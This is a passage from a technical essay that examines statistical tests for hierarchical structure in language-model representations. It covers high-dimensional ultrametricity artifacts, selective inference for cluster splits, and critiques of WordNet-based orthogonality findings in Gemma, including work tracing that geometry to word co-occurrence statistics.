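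The exact conditions do better. Any three of the four items form a right-angled triangle with sides 1, 2 and 2.236, so the two longest sides differ by 12%. The two largest four-point sums are 4.472 and 4, and 2δ divided by the diameter is 0.21. A more direct check is to compute bird − fish − tree + lily, which is zero in crossed data. In the nested toy example, with the flower in place of the lily, the result has length 2.

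Tests based on triangles can make unstructured points look like a tree when the vectors have many dimensions. If the coordinates of points in d dimensions are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the difference between two points has variance 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance itself is then about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the value of d. At d = 2048, a plausible width for a layer of a language model, distances average 64, and their standard deviation is only 1.6% of that. In nearly every triple, the two longest distances agree to within 5%, so the points look ultrametric.

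Murtagh (2008) measured this effect in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data*. Murtagh sampled three points at a time, found the smallest angle of the triangle they formed, and counted the triangle as ultrametric if the other two angles differed by at most 2 degrees. Each result below comes from 300 triangles. The random data are 100 points from one normal distribution, and the clustered data are two groups of 100 points whose means differ by 10 on every coordinate.

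| Dimensions | Random points, ultrametric | of which equilateral | Two clusters, ultrametric | of which equilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 200 | 36% | 14% | 23% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 77% | 62% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 22% |

(The equilateral columns give shares of all triangles.) At 20 dimensions, the two clusters are far enough apart to be obvious in a plot, but only 8% of their triangles count as ultrametric. For structureless points in 2,000 dimensions, 80% do. The total score depends much more on the number of dimensions than on whether the points form groups.

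The kind of triangle is more informative. If two groups are equal in size, about a quarter of all triples fall within one group and form nearly equilateral triangles. The rest have two members in one group and one in the other, so they form triangles with two long sides and a short base. Murtagh's figures at 20,000 dimensions are close to that prediction, with 22% of triangles equilateral and 74% having a short base. Murtagh concludes that very high-dimensional data are inherently hierarchical, but grants that the hierarchy may be trivial. A trivial hierarchy can't support a claim about concepts, because an equilateral triangle has no nesting and even the short-based triangles here come from two flat groups.

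The effect depends on the data's effective number of dimensions, not the number of units. This effective number is D = (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the data's principal axes. Distances between Gaussian points have a relative spread of roughly 1/√(2D), so a layer of 2,048 units with D = 20 has a spread of about 16%, and its triangles are far from equilateral. An analyst can compute D first to judge how serious the problem is.

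Ordinary data processing can have the same effect. *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* points out that adding a large enough constant to every distance makes them all nearly equal. If 10 is added to each distance in the crossed example, the two longest sides of every triangle differ by 2% instead of 12%, and 2δ over the diameter falls from 0.21 to 0.04. The cophenetic correlation stays at 0.98 because adding a constant to every distance doesn't change it. Rounding can also have this effect. In *Fast, Linear Time, m-Adic Hierarchical Clustering for Search and Retrieval* (2011), data on 20,000 chemicals became highly ultrametric when stored to one digit, but only 2 of 2,000 sampled triangles had two long sides and a short base, compared with 1,062 at two digits.

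These baselines affect how to interpret recent hyperbolicity results. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models by their outputs and reports that the distances between them violate the four-point condition by 1.5% of the diameter on average, and by 12 to 16% at worst. For random points in 2,048 dimensions, the two largest sums differ on average by about 0.85, or a little over 1% of the diameter. The average alone therefore cannot establish that the distances between language models are tree-like. They may still be, since they could vary much more than the distances between random points.

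Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied the measure to ten open models. They sampled 2,000 sets of four token vectors for each of 818,904 combinations of prompt and layer. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, the median score was about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last layer, which they interpreted as a move towards tree-like structure. But their printed formula divides δ, not 2δ, by the diameter, so it cannot give a score above 0.5. The published values must come from a different calculation, and their absolute size means little until that calculation is known. The drop between layers may be real, but Yang and colleagues do not compare it with random vectors of matching spread, so a change in the vectors' lengths or effective dimension could explain it as well as a hierarchy could.

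### Testing individual splits

Instead of scoring the whole tree, an analyst can test whether one of its splits separates two real groups. A standard test for a difference between the two cluster means gives misleadingly small p-values, because the split itself makes the means differ. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from one standard normal distribution and splits them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. With a known variance of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so the difference of 1.6 is 8 standard errors. The p-value is around 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution.

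Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show the same failure for dendrograms. They simulated 2,000 data sets, each with 100 points from a single two-dimensional normal distribution, cut an average-linkage tree into three clusters and tested a random pair of clusters. The p-values were far too small. They were also far too small when the researchers clustered half the data, assigned each point in the other half to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours, and tested only the second half. Splitting the data fails because the assignment uses the same values that the test then compares. In the one-dimensional example, new numbers sorted by the old cut also average 0.8 and −0.8.

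Their remedy is to ask how often, among data sets that would have produced these same two clusters, the difference between the means would be at least this large if the true means were equal. The method slides the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, keeping everything else fixed, and records the separations at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters. It then compares the observed separation only with those. In one illustration, the observed separation is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters for any separation above 2.8. If each cluster had two points in two dimensions, with unit variance, the naive p-value would be 0.0003. Because the clusters would be tested only if their separation exceeded 2.8, the conditional p-value would be 0.017, fifty times larger.

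The correction is exact if the observations are independent and the coordinates are uncorrelated, with the same known variance. Units in a network are strongly correlated, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so an analyst would at least have to remove the correlations and take one vector per text. Gao and colleagues also treat the case of unknown variance, and note that the extra conditions can make the test less likely to detect a real difference. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to single coordinates, so an analyst could test whether one unit really differs between two clusters.

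Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, designed a test that goes through a whole dendrogram split by split, starting at the root.

1. Take all the items below the split and fit one normal distribution to them, including its covariance.
2. Simulate 1,000 data sets of the same size from that distribution.
3. Cluster each simulated set with the same distance and linkage, and record how strong its top split is.
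4. The p-value is the share of simulated splits at least as strong as the real one.

Step 3 corrects for testing clusters on the data that formed them, because the simulated splits are also the best the algorithm could find. To limit false positives over the whole tree, a split over N_j of the N items passes only if its p-value is below α(N_j − 1)/(N − 1) and the split above it has passed. In one example with 150 points, a split divides 96 of them into 43 and 53. With α = 0.05, the cutoff is 0.032. The p-value based on merge height is 0.020, so this split passes if the root split does.

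A pass means that one normal distribution does not describe the items, which can happen even if they don't form two groups. Many units output exactly zero on most inputs and a positive number on the rest, which no normal distribution does, so their activations could pass without forming clusters. A second problem would remain even with better statistics for single splits. Suppose each corner of the crossed rectangle holds a tight cloud of many points. The root split passes, since the data are clearly not one normal cloud, and so do both splits below it, so the dendrogram has two significant levels even though the data have no hierarchy. Four tight clouds at equal distances from one another pass in the same way.

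Resampling has the same limit. The analyst resamples the units or the inputs with replacement, clusters again and counts how often each branch returns. The program pvclust does this by resampling the columns of the data table, using methods biologists developed for evolutionary trees. Resampling would expose the fragile split in the example of five units on a line, where moving one unit slightly changed the groups. In the crossed example, however, moderate noise never changes the merges, because 1 is well below 2, so a branch for "animal" could return in every resample. Stability across samples from one network also doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same branch.

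### What each null model rules out

All these comparisons rely on a null model, a way of generating data without the claimed structure. A significant result rules out only the null model used, and common null models differ widely in which properties of the real data they preserve.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a rejection supports | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
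| Random directions | Number and length of the vectors | The arrangement is not random | Any structure at all |
| Each coordinate shuffled across items | Each unit's own distribution | Units vary together | A line, a ring or crossed attributes |
| Normal distribution with matched covariance | The overall shape of the cloud | The data are not one normal cloud | Flat groups, crossed groups, skewed activations |
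| Labels shuffled among the leaves | The tree and all distances | The labels fit the tree better than chance | A tree that the algorithm imposed on a different structure |
| Same groups with equally distant centres | The groups and their spread | Some groups are closer than others | Crossed attributes, a line or a ring |

The result of a test that shuffles coordinates depends on the choice of axes. If one unit carries the animal-plant attribute and another carries land-water, shuffling each across many items gives the same four corners in similar numbers, so crossed data look no more clustered than the shuffled data. If the two units instead carry the sum and the difference of the attributes, as they easily may, shuffling scatters the items over sixteen positions, and the real data look far more clustered than the shuffled data. The network holds the same information in both cases. A null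 that matches the data's covariance does not depend on the choice of axes, so it is the safer default for testing whether groups exist.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used several of these null models on a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b. They grouped the features once by how often they fire within the same 256 tokens of text and once by the angles between their decoder directions. Agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than when the researchers shuffled the labels of one of them. In a second test, a classifier predicted a feature's firing group from its direction, and it beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures measure how confidently chance can be ruled out, and they grow with the number of features, so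 they don't measure how neat the groups are.

The two tests show that features which fire together also point in similar directions. When the features were divided into two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other English text. Dividing them into three mainly split the English group into short messages and dialogue on one side and long scientific papers on the other. This is a promising sign of nesting, because the method found the three groups without building them from the two, but neither null model tests it. The same researchers also looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king, queen, which crossed attributes produce. At first they found mostly noise. The parallelograms became much clearer after they used known groups of word pairs to remove directions unrelated to meaning, such as one for word length. The lack of visible parallelograms in raw vectors is therefore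 poor evidence that the structure is a tree.

### Comparing a tree with other forms

Instead of rejecting null models one by one, an analyst can fit a tree and other structures to the same data and see which fits best. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, generated artificial distances from either a tree or a flat plane, added noise, and fitted both models to each set. The model that matched the source of the data fitted better at every noise level. The skewness of the distances and the share of elongated triangles also helped to distinguish the two kinds of data. When they fitted both models to about twenty sets of real data, one model fitted clearly better in most cases. Skewness alone would not distinguish the crossed rectangle from the nested example, though, because both have four long distances and two short ones.

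*Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) describes an alternative to a plane or an ordinary tree, in which marked segments of a tree stand for overlapping clusters. Such a tree could divide the rectangle into animals and plants and put the same mark on the fish and the lily because both live in water. If this tree fits clearly better than an ordinary one, the data contain a cluster that includes items from different branches.

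Kemp and Tenenbaum made the comparison systematic in *The Discovery of Structural Form* (2008). Their program considers a list of forms, among them separate groups, a chain, a ring, a tree and a grid. Each form comes with a rule about which connections it allows; in a ring, for example, every node has exactly two neighbours. The items sit on the nodes, and several similar items may share one. For each form F, the program searches for the graph S of that form that best explains the data D, and scores it by Bayes' rule:

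P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F).

The first factor is high when neighbouring items have similar values on most features. The second favours graphs with fewer nodes, so a form cannot score highest just by giving every item its own node. The highest score determines both the form and the graph. The method found a tree for animals, a ring for colours, a chain for the votes of Supreme Court judges and separate groups for friendships among prisoners.

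This is close to what a claim of hierarchy in a network needs, because it compares the tree with a flat grouping and a grid on equal terms. But the test must include enough items. With only four, a two-by-two grid and a ring are the same graph, so the crossed rectangle can't be evidence for one over the other. The first factor also treats features as independent, which is a serious problem if the features are units. Suppose 100 independent features each favour the tree by 0.1 on the log scale, for a total of 10. If a layer contains 40 near-copies of each, the total becomes 400 without any new evidence. An analyst can reduce this error by combining redundant units first, or by checking that the tree also scores best on inputs left out of the fit.

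The list of forms is a further restriction. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, object that real domains often depart from every form on it. Evolution arranges animals in a tree, but people also reason about them by habitat, by size and by whether they hunt or are hunted, and these cut across its branches. Their own program drops the list. It allows any graph and maximises

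Σ log P(feature | S) − β × (number of connections in S),

with β usually set to 6, so each connection has to earn its place by explaining the features. On artificial data with 1,000 features, it recovered a tree, a ring and a set of flat clusters exactly in all ten runs, and a grid in nine. It never recovered a chain exactly, because merging the last two objects at each end saves connections.

This program learned much the same structure as Kemp and Tenenbaum's from a table of 33 animals and 102 features, without being told to look for a tree. That is better evidence of a hierarchy than any dendrogram of the same table, because the program could have returned a different graph. However, it does not identify the form of the graph it returns, and Lake and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing β. An analyst who applied it to a network would have to show that the branches remain across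 a reasonable range of β values.

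## Checking whether concept directions nest

Fitting a tree to distances doesn't show that the network has a vector for "animal". Park and colleagues test the refinement claim by estimating a vector for each WordNet category from its words, then checking whether the difference between a child category's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's vector. In the language model Gemma-2B, the two are nearly perpendicular across hundreds of categories. But meaningless categories also pass this test as long as the child's words are a subset of the parent's, so the evidence for a hierarchy has to come from other tests, which meaningless categories fail.

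### Whitening and the causal inner product

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the choice of coordinates, which a language model's behaviour does not determine. If an analyst multiplies every token's unembedding vector γ(y) by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, the dot products between token and context vectors stay the same, and so do the model's output probabilities, but the angles between token vectors can change. Subtracting one fixed vector from every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the dot products in a context equally.

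To choose among these coordinate systems, Park and colleagues use pairs of concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it describes. They call a dot product a causal inner product if it makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular, and they estimate it by whitening the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ]).

An analyst computes the mean E[γ] and the covariance over the whole vocabulary. After whitening, the token vectors have variance 1 in every direction. Token vectors and context vectors now share one space, so the analyst can estimate a vector from words and add it to a context vector.

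Adding a vector ℓ to the context changes the log of the probability ratio between tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). A pure "animal" vector must leave the ratio between any two animal words unchanged, so every animal word must have the same dot product with it. All other words must also share one dot product with it, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. The theory then scales ℓ so that each animal word's dot product with it equals |ℓ|².

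The prediction about nesting follows from the same idea. Bird minus animal is the vector that makes birds more probable relative to other animals. Adding "animal" must not affect that contrast, so

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

Similar arguments imply that the "animal" direction and animal − plant are both perpendicular to bird − mammal, and that animal − organism is perpendicular to bird − animal.

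The theory predicts that the vectors for categories on the same level form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for bird, fish and mammal lay on one line, moving along it could not make fish more probable without changing the relative probabilities of bird and mammal. In a model that can set all three probabilities freely, the vectors must therefore form a triangle.

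### The WordNet experiments

To the nested word lists from WordNet, Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. If μ is the mean of a synset's whitened word vectors and C their covariance, its concept vector is

ℓ = (u · μ)u, where u = C⁻¹μ / |C⁻¹μ|.

This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The factor C⁻¹ gives more weight to directions along which the words of the category have similar values. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, far more than the number of words in a typical category, so the researchers estimated C with a method that shrinks it towards a multiple of the identity matrix.

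The researchers first checked that the vectors generalise to new words. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0.

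Next they added the normalised difference between two parent vectors to the context. The table shows the resulting change in the log probability ratio, as a mean and standard deviation over pairs of words.

| Vector added | Change between the two parents | Contrast within one parent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
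| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The main test measures the cosine between the parent category's vector and the difference vector, child minus parent. This cosine was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, but far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in a second model, LLaMA-3-8B. When Gemma's token vectors were centred but not whitened, the cosines were no longer close to 0.

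### Categories without meaning

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the analysis on categories of unrelated words, opposites such as joy and sadness, and random data, and found the same perpendicular vectors and simplices. They attribute this to whitening, which makes almost all vectors in a high-dimensional space almost perpendicular to each other.

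Their proof covers the case in which the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Put k linearly independent token vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Leaving the centring aside, whitening turns X into Y = (XXᵀ)^(−1/2)X, with a pseudo-inverse if there are more dimensions than tokens. The dot products among the whitened tokens are then

YᵀY = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X = I,

so every token has length one and is perpendicular to every other. Two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.99 end up exactly as far apart as "dog" and "diamond". A trained matrix and a random one end up with identical angles, and the angles no longer contain any information about language. (Centring first gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1) instead of 0, which changes none of the conclusions about nesting.)

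The simplex result is even easier to get by accident. Any three vectors that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and up to 2,049 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost surely form a simplex. Park and colleagues also show that the words for mammals, birds, fish and reptiles gather at the corners of their simplex. This also happens with perpendicular token vectors and arbitrary categories, because each corner is defined as the mean of the words that gather there.

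The result for categories of unrelated words is a more serious problem for the theory than the result for opposites, because the theory was meant to describe how meaning is represented. The theory doesn't require the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" to point in opposite directions, since a context such as "she felt a mixture of" makes both words more probable.

### Nested word lists are enough

The simplest version of the problem takes a few lines. Suppose the tokens are perpendicular and have length one. Let the parent vector p be the mean of n tokens, and the child vector c the mean of m of those same tokens. Each of the m shared tokens contributes (1/m)(1/n) to the dot product of the two means, so

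c · p = m · (1/m) · (1/n) = 1/n.

The squared length of the parent is n · (1/n²), which is also 1/n. Therefore

(c − p) · p = 1/n − 1/n = 0.

The calculation does not depend on what the words mean. In an appendix, Park and colleagues give an example where the child list is {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent list adds {France, scientist, diamond}. Both quantities are 1/6 in this example. They also prove in the appendix that random vectors with nested word lists give perpendicular differences with high probability, so the two sides agree on this part of the mathematics. The other three predictions also hold for any nested lists of perpendicular tokens.

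Now replace the parent with n tokens that include none of the child's. The dot product c · p becomes 0, and the cosine between c − p and p becomes

−(1/n) / √[(1/m + 1/n)(1/n)] = −√(m/(n + m)).

For a parent of 100 words and a child of 20, this cosine is −0.41. A control that assigns the wrong parent therefore moves the cosine far from 0 even if no category has any meaning. It removes both the nesting of the word lists and the relation in meaning, so it can't show which of the two produced the original result. The random-parent baseline in Gemma has this flaw.

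Part of the result doesn't need perpendicular tokens. Suppose every concept vector is a mean, and the children of a category divide all its words among themselves. The parent is then the average of its children, weighted by their sizes, so the dot products of child − parent with the parent, weighted the same way, average exactly 0 whatever the token vectors are. If each dot product is also close to 0, no child's mean lies much further along the parent's direction than any other's. This depends on the token vectors, but arbitrary subsets of the parent's words would show it too.

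### How far the derivation applies to Gemma

The actual estimator gives the same result as a plain mean when the token vectors are perpendicular. Every word in a category then has the same dot product with the category's mean μ, so the words don't vary in that direction. The shrunken covariance therefore only multiplies μ by a constant, so u points along μ and the formula returns ℓ = μ. The two estimates differ somewhat for real token vectors. Park and colleagues prefer their estimator because projections onto the plain mean vary more from word to word.

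The size of the vocabulary matters more. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. After whitening, the typical cosine between two tokens is about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, which is roughly as low as so many vectors can go. For random vectors with nested word lists, the cosine between child − parent and parent is also within about 0.02 of 0. Trained vectors are not random, and related words can remain much closer than this average. But when Park and colleagues shuffled Gemma's token vectors among the words and used the complete word lists, the cosines stayed close to 0, so the main test gives the same result whether or not the vectors match the words' meanings.

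The experiment that adds parent differences to the context has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues estimated those vectors from complete word lists, and the change they report is the same in every context, so the table is calculated from token vectors, not from what the model writes. Whitened tokens have a mean squared length of 2,048. For two made-up parents of 100 random tokens each, the expected change between the parents is √(2,048 × 2/100), or 6.4, while the expected change between two made-up children of one parent is 0. Both changes have a standard deviation of about 1.4, because whitened tokens have variance 1 along any direction and the table compares two tokens at a time.

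Arbitrary word lists would therefore also give near-zero changes within a parent. The spread of these changes is as large as for random pairs, so adding the vector does shift the odds between many individual mammals and reptiles, although the average stays near zero. The changes between parents are more informative. With at least 50 words in each category, made-up parents could produce a change of only about 9. The change for scientists and contestants is 14.4, well above that limit, which suggests that the words in each category share a direction. The change for plants and animals is 5.1, below that limit, and is hard to interpret without the sizes of the two lists.

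### Tests that made-up categories fail

Some of the experiments use information that nested lists do not provide. The table compares the results for WordNet in Gemma with the results that perpendicular tokens with arbitrary nested categories would give.

| Test | Made-up categories | WordNet in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Child − parent against parent, all words | 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with 70% of the words for each vector | −0.14 to −0.24 | Near 0 |
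| Held-out words projected onto their category | 0 | Near 1 |
| Cosine between two sibling categories | 0 | Positive |

The second row contains Park and colleagues' best answer to the objection about nested lists. They drew 70% of the words independently for each synset, so some of the child's words were missing from its parent's sample. The cosine stayed near 0 with the original token vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled ones, and they conclude that the perpendicular structure reflects meaning.

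The −0.2 is about what sampling alone predicts. The product c · p still averages 1/n, but the parent's mean now rests on fewer tokens, so its squared length rises to 1/(0.7n). The cosine becomes roughly

−0.3 / √(n/m − 0.4),

which is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.14 if it has five times as many. Why the original vectors escape this effect is more interesting. Suppose a tenth of each word's squared length lies along a direction that all the parent's words share. For a parent of 100 words and a child of 20, the cosine then shrinks from −0.14 to about −0.05. The original vectors therefore show that the words of a parent category have something in common, which a list such as {dog, sandwich, running} lacks.

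However, that calculation holds for any 20 of the parent's 100 words. An arbitrary subset of animals that includes "dog", "trout" and "wasp" would work as well as the birds. The experiment supports a shared direction for animals but not a further level at which birds are a unit. A suitable control would keep each parent and replace its children with random subsets of the parent's words. If those subsets also gave cosines near 0, the test could not distinguish a taxonomy from a set of coherent but flat categories.

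The held-out words are stronger evidence that the categories have directions, since a new member of an arbitrary list would not be expected to project onto the list's mean. But the shuffled baseline of 0 is probably too low. The lists contain several forms of each word, and a random split can put "dogs" and "Dog" among the training words and "dog" among the test words. If every word had four forms with a cosine of 0.5 between any two of them, held-out words from an arbitrary category would project to about 0.5. Shuffling gives each form an unrelated vector, which removes this similarity along with the meaning. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would fix the problem. Held-out projections near 1 are still well above 0.5, so I expect most of the effect would remain.

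Comparing sibling categories comes closest to testing the hierarchy itself. If bird and mammal each consist of the animal vector plus a part of their own, their vectors should be similar even though their word lists share few words. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between all pairs of noun categories with their distances in WordNet and found that categories close in WordNet had similar vectors. After shuffling, siblings were nearly perpendicular, but parents and children still resembled each other because their lists share words. If the token vectors are perpendicular, a list of m words nested in a list of n gives a cosine of √(m/n), or 0.45 for 20 words out of 100. A single summary number should therefore exclude every pair in which one list contains the other. Siblings should also be compared with unrelated noun categories, because any two lists of English nouns may share a direction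 that separates them from the code fragments and foreign words in the vocabulary.

Even a clear result for siblings is stronger evidence for a tree-like pattern of similarities than for refinement, because crossed attributes can also make siblings similar. Nava and Wyart built vectors from a model of word co-occurrence alone, and these also give cosines near 0 between child − parent and parent.

### Later work on the same geometry

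*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the findings in its abstract as "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This description fits the simplices and the main perpendicularity test, but not the held-out words or the siblings. In a conference talk in April 2025, Park and colleagues repeated their three main claims and showed the shuffled control for similarities, but did not discuss the criticism.

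The evidence on whether whitened coordinates are the right choice is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports that a hierarchical SAE trained on unwhitened token vectors learned no coherent features. But *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that whitening reduced the agreement between a model's word vectors and human ratings by about 20%. Human ratings of different qualities are correlated, and whitening removes some of that correlation from the vectors. Because whitening changes the angles between vectors, it can be useful for finding features but a poor basis for claims about angles.

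Some of the original researchers have since moved away from the flat geometry behind these tests. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that the distance between two context vectors should reflect how much the model's output probabilities differ, and that no flat geometry can capture this. They also point out that differences in log probability, the measure in the earlier table, can stay constant while the probabilities change a lot. In one example, they gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence ending in "to build and" and added a vector for third-person verbs. Probability should have moved from "maintain" to "maintains", but at intermediate strengths much of it went to unrelated words such as "to". Their alternative method, which takes small steps adjusted to the current output probabilities, largely avoided this.

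That work studies how to change one concept without disturbing others, and it does not retest parents and children or address the nested lists. Like the WordNet experiments, it mostly examines the model's final layer. Whitening the unembedding matrix provides coordinates only for that layer, so even a sound result there would not show whether earlier layers represent a bird as a kind of animal.

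## Tracing the hierarchy to word statistics

Park and colleagues derived their geometry from what a language model should be able to do, such as change "bird" to "fish" without changing the probability of naming an animal. Nava and Wyart derive much the same geometry from how often words occur near each other in text. If their explanation is right, vectors computed from word counts should also show the hierarchy without any language model, and the strongest directions among those vectors should separate the broadest categories.

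### From word counts to a tree

Nava and Wyart counted how often pairs of nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. Let P_ij be the share of all counted pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i the overall share of word i. They measured the association between two words by

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often, and it cannot exceed 2. On average, it falls as the number of WordNet links d between the words increases, roughly following the curve

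f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235d).

On this curve, a parent and child such as "animal" and "bird" occur together about 80% more often than chance. Siblings such as "bird" and "fish" (d = 2) occur together 18% more often than chance, and cousins such as "bird" and "tree" (d = 4) 1.4% more often.

The theory then treats the average as exact, a strong simplification that makes M depend only on d. For example, "organism" and "fish" are both two links from "bird", so both pairs get the same value. Nava and Wyart checked whether the decline only reflects how specific two words' closest shared ancestor is, and found that M still falls with distance among pairs whose closest shared ancestors lie at the same depth.

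Word2vec, an older method, learns one vector for each word by predicting the word's neighbours in text. To a good approximation, training finds the vectors whose dot products reproduce M as closely as possible, and these can be built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each word's weight in an eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of that word's vector. If the vectors have only a few coordinates, those come from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

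For bird, fish, tree and flower, the fitted curve gives this matrix:

| | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Fish | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Tree | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| Flower | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) contrast animals with plants. Multiplying the bird row by them gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014, or about 2.11. The fish row gives the same number and the two plant rows give its negative, so these weights are an eigenvector. The next table lists all four eigenvectors, with the eigenvalues of the same patterns when organism, animal and plant are added to the matrix.

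| Pattern | Weights on the four words | Eigenvalue, four words | Eigenvalue, seven words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.16 | 3.47 |
| Animals against plants | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2.11 | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Tree against flower | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Vectors with only the first two coordinates would separate animals from plants but give bird and fish the same position. (The seven-word matrix has three more eigenvalues, 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, for patterns that contrast words at different depths.)

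Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in every perfect binary tree if the curve is positive and always decreasing. Exchanging two sibling branches changes no distance, so the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each has either the same values on both branches or the same values with opposite signs. The part of the matrix that describes a low split is a corner of the part that describes a higher one. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of its corner, so the leading eigenvalue of a higher split is at least as large as that of a lower one.

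However, single eigenvectors are hard to compare with real data. With four words, the first two eigenvalues differ by only 0.06, and the two sibling splits have equal eigenvalues, so small irregularities in the counts can mix the patterns. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the spaces spanned by several leading eigenvectors.

### Tests in word counts and in Gemma

The main test used perfect binary trees of 15 nouns, with three levels of branching. Only 21 WordNet concepts had enough suitable words below them to serve as roots, and Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees from each. For every tree, they took the top k eigenvectors v that the curve predicts and the top k eigenvectors u of the dot products between the actual word vectors, and computed

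g(k) = (1/k) Σ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²,

where i and j both run from 1 to k. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and it averages k/15 if they are unrelated.

Both word2vec and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among all the words. They also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so the scores depend on which vector belongs to which word within a tree. For Gemma, the agreement held with and without whitening, which makes it more robust than the tests based on perpendicular concept vectors.

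The Gemma result is more impressive than the word2vec result. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors from the top 2,048 eigenvectors of M instead of training the model, so that comparison mostly tests whether the counts for particular trees follow the average curve. Gemma's vectors come from separate training on other text, yet they agree with a curve fitted to Wikipedia.

The evidence is weaker inside the models. Nava and Wyart tested only one middle layer each in Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, and their inputs were single words such as "Cat" rather than sentences. The scores were above the baselines but much lower than for the unembedding. The low scores could come from the unusual inputs, the choice of layer, or a weaker hierarchy.

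Neither kind of shuffling tests the tree against crossed attributes. Suppose the water lily replaces the flower again, and sharing a habitat raises the association of bird with tree and of fish with lily from 0.014 to 0.08. The eigenvalues become 2.23 for all four together, 2.04 for animals against plants, 1.87 for land against water and 1.73 for the remaining pattern. The first two eigenvectors are exactly those of the tree, so g(2) is 1 even though the attributes cross. The two structures differ in the last two eigenvalues, which would be equal in a tree. A 15-word tree that includes the parents would be harder to reproduce with crossed attributes, but Nava and Wyart did not test that alternative.

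Nava and Wyart found near-zero cosines in Park and colleagues' parent-child test using vectors built only from the curve and the WordNet distances, with 70% of the words for each category. The cosines were not exactly 0 even without noise. Held-out words also projected more strongly onto their own category than random words did. Made-up categories would not give these results. But the vectors contain the WordNet tree because they were built from its distances. The experiment therefore shows that a decline of association with distance is enough to produce Park and colleagues' geometry, while the evidence that real text has such a decline comes from the counts.

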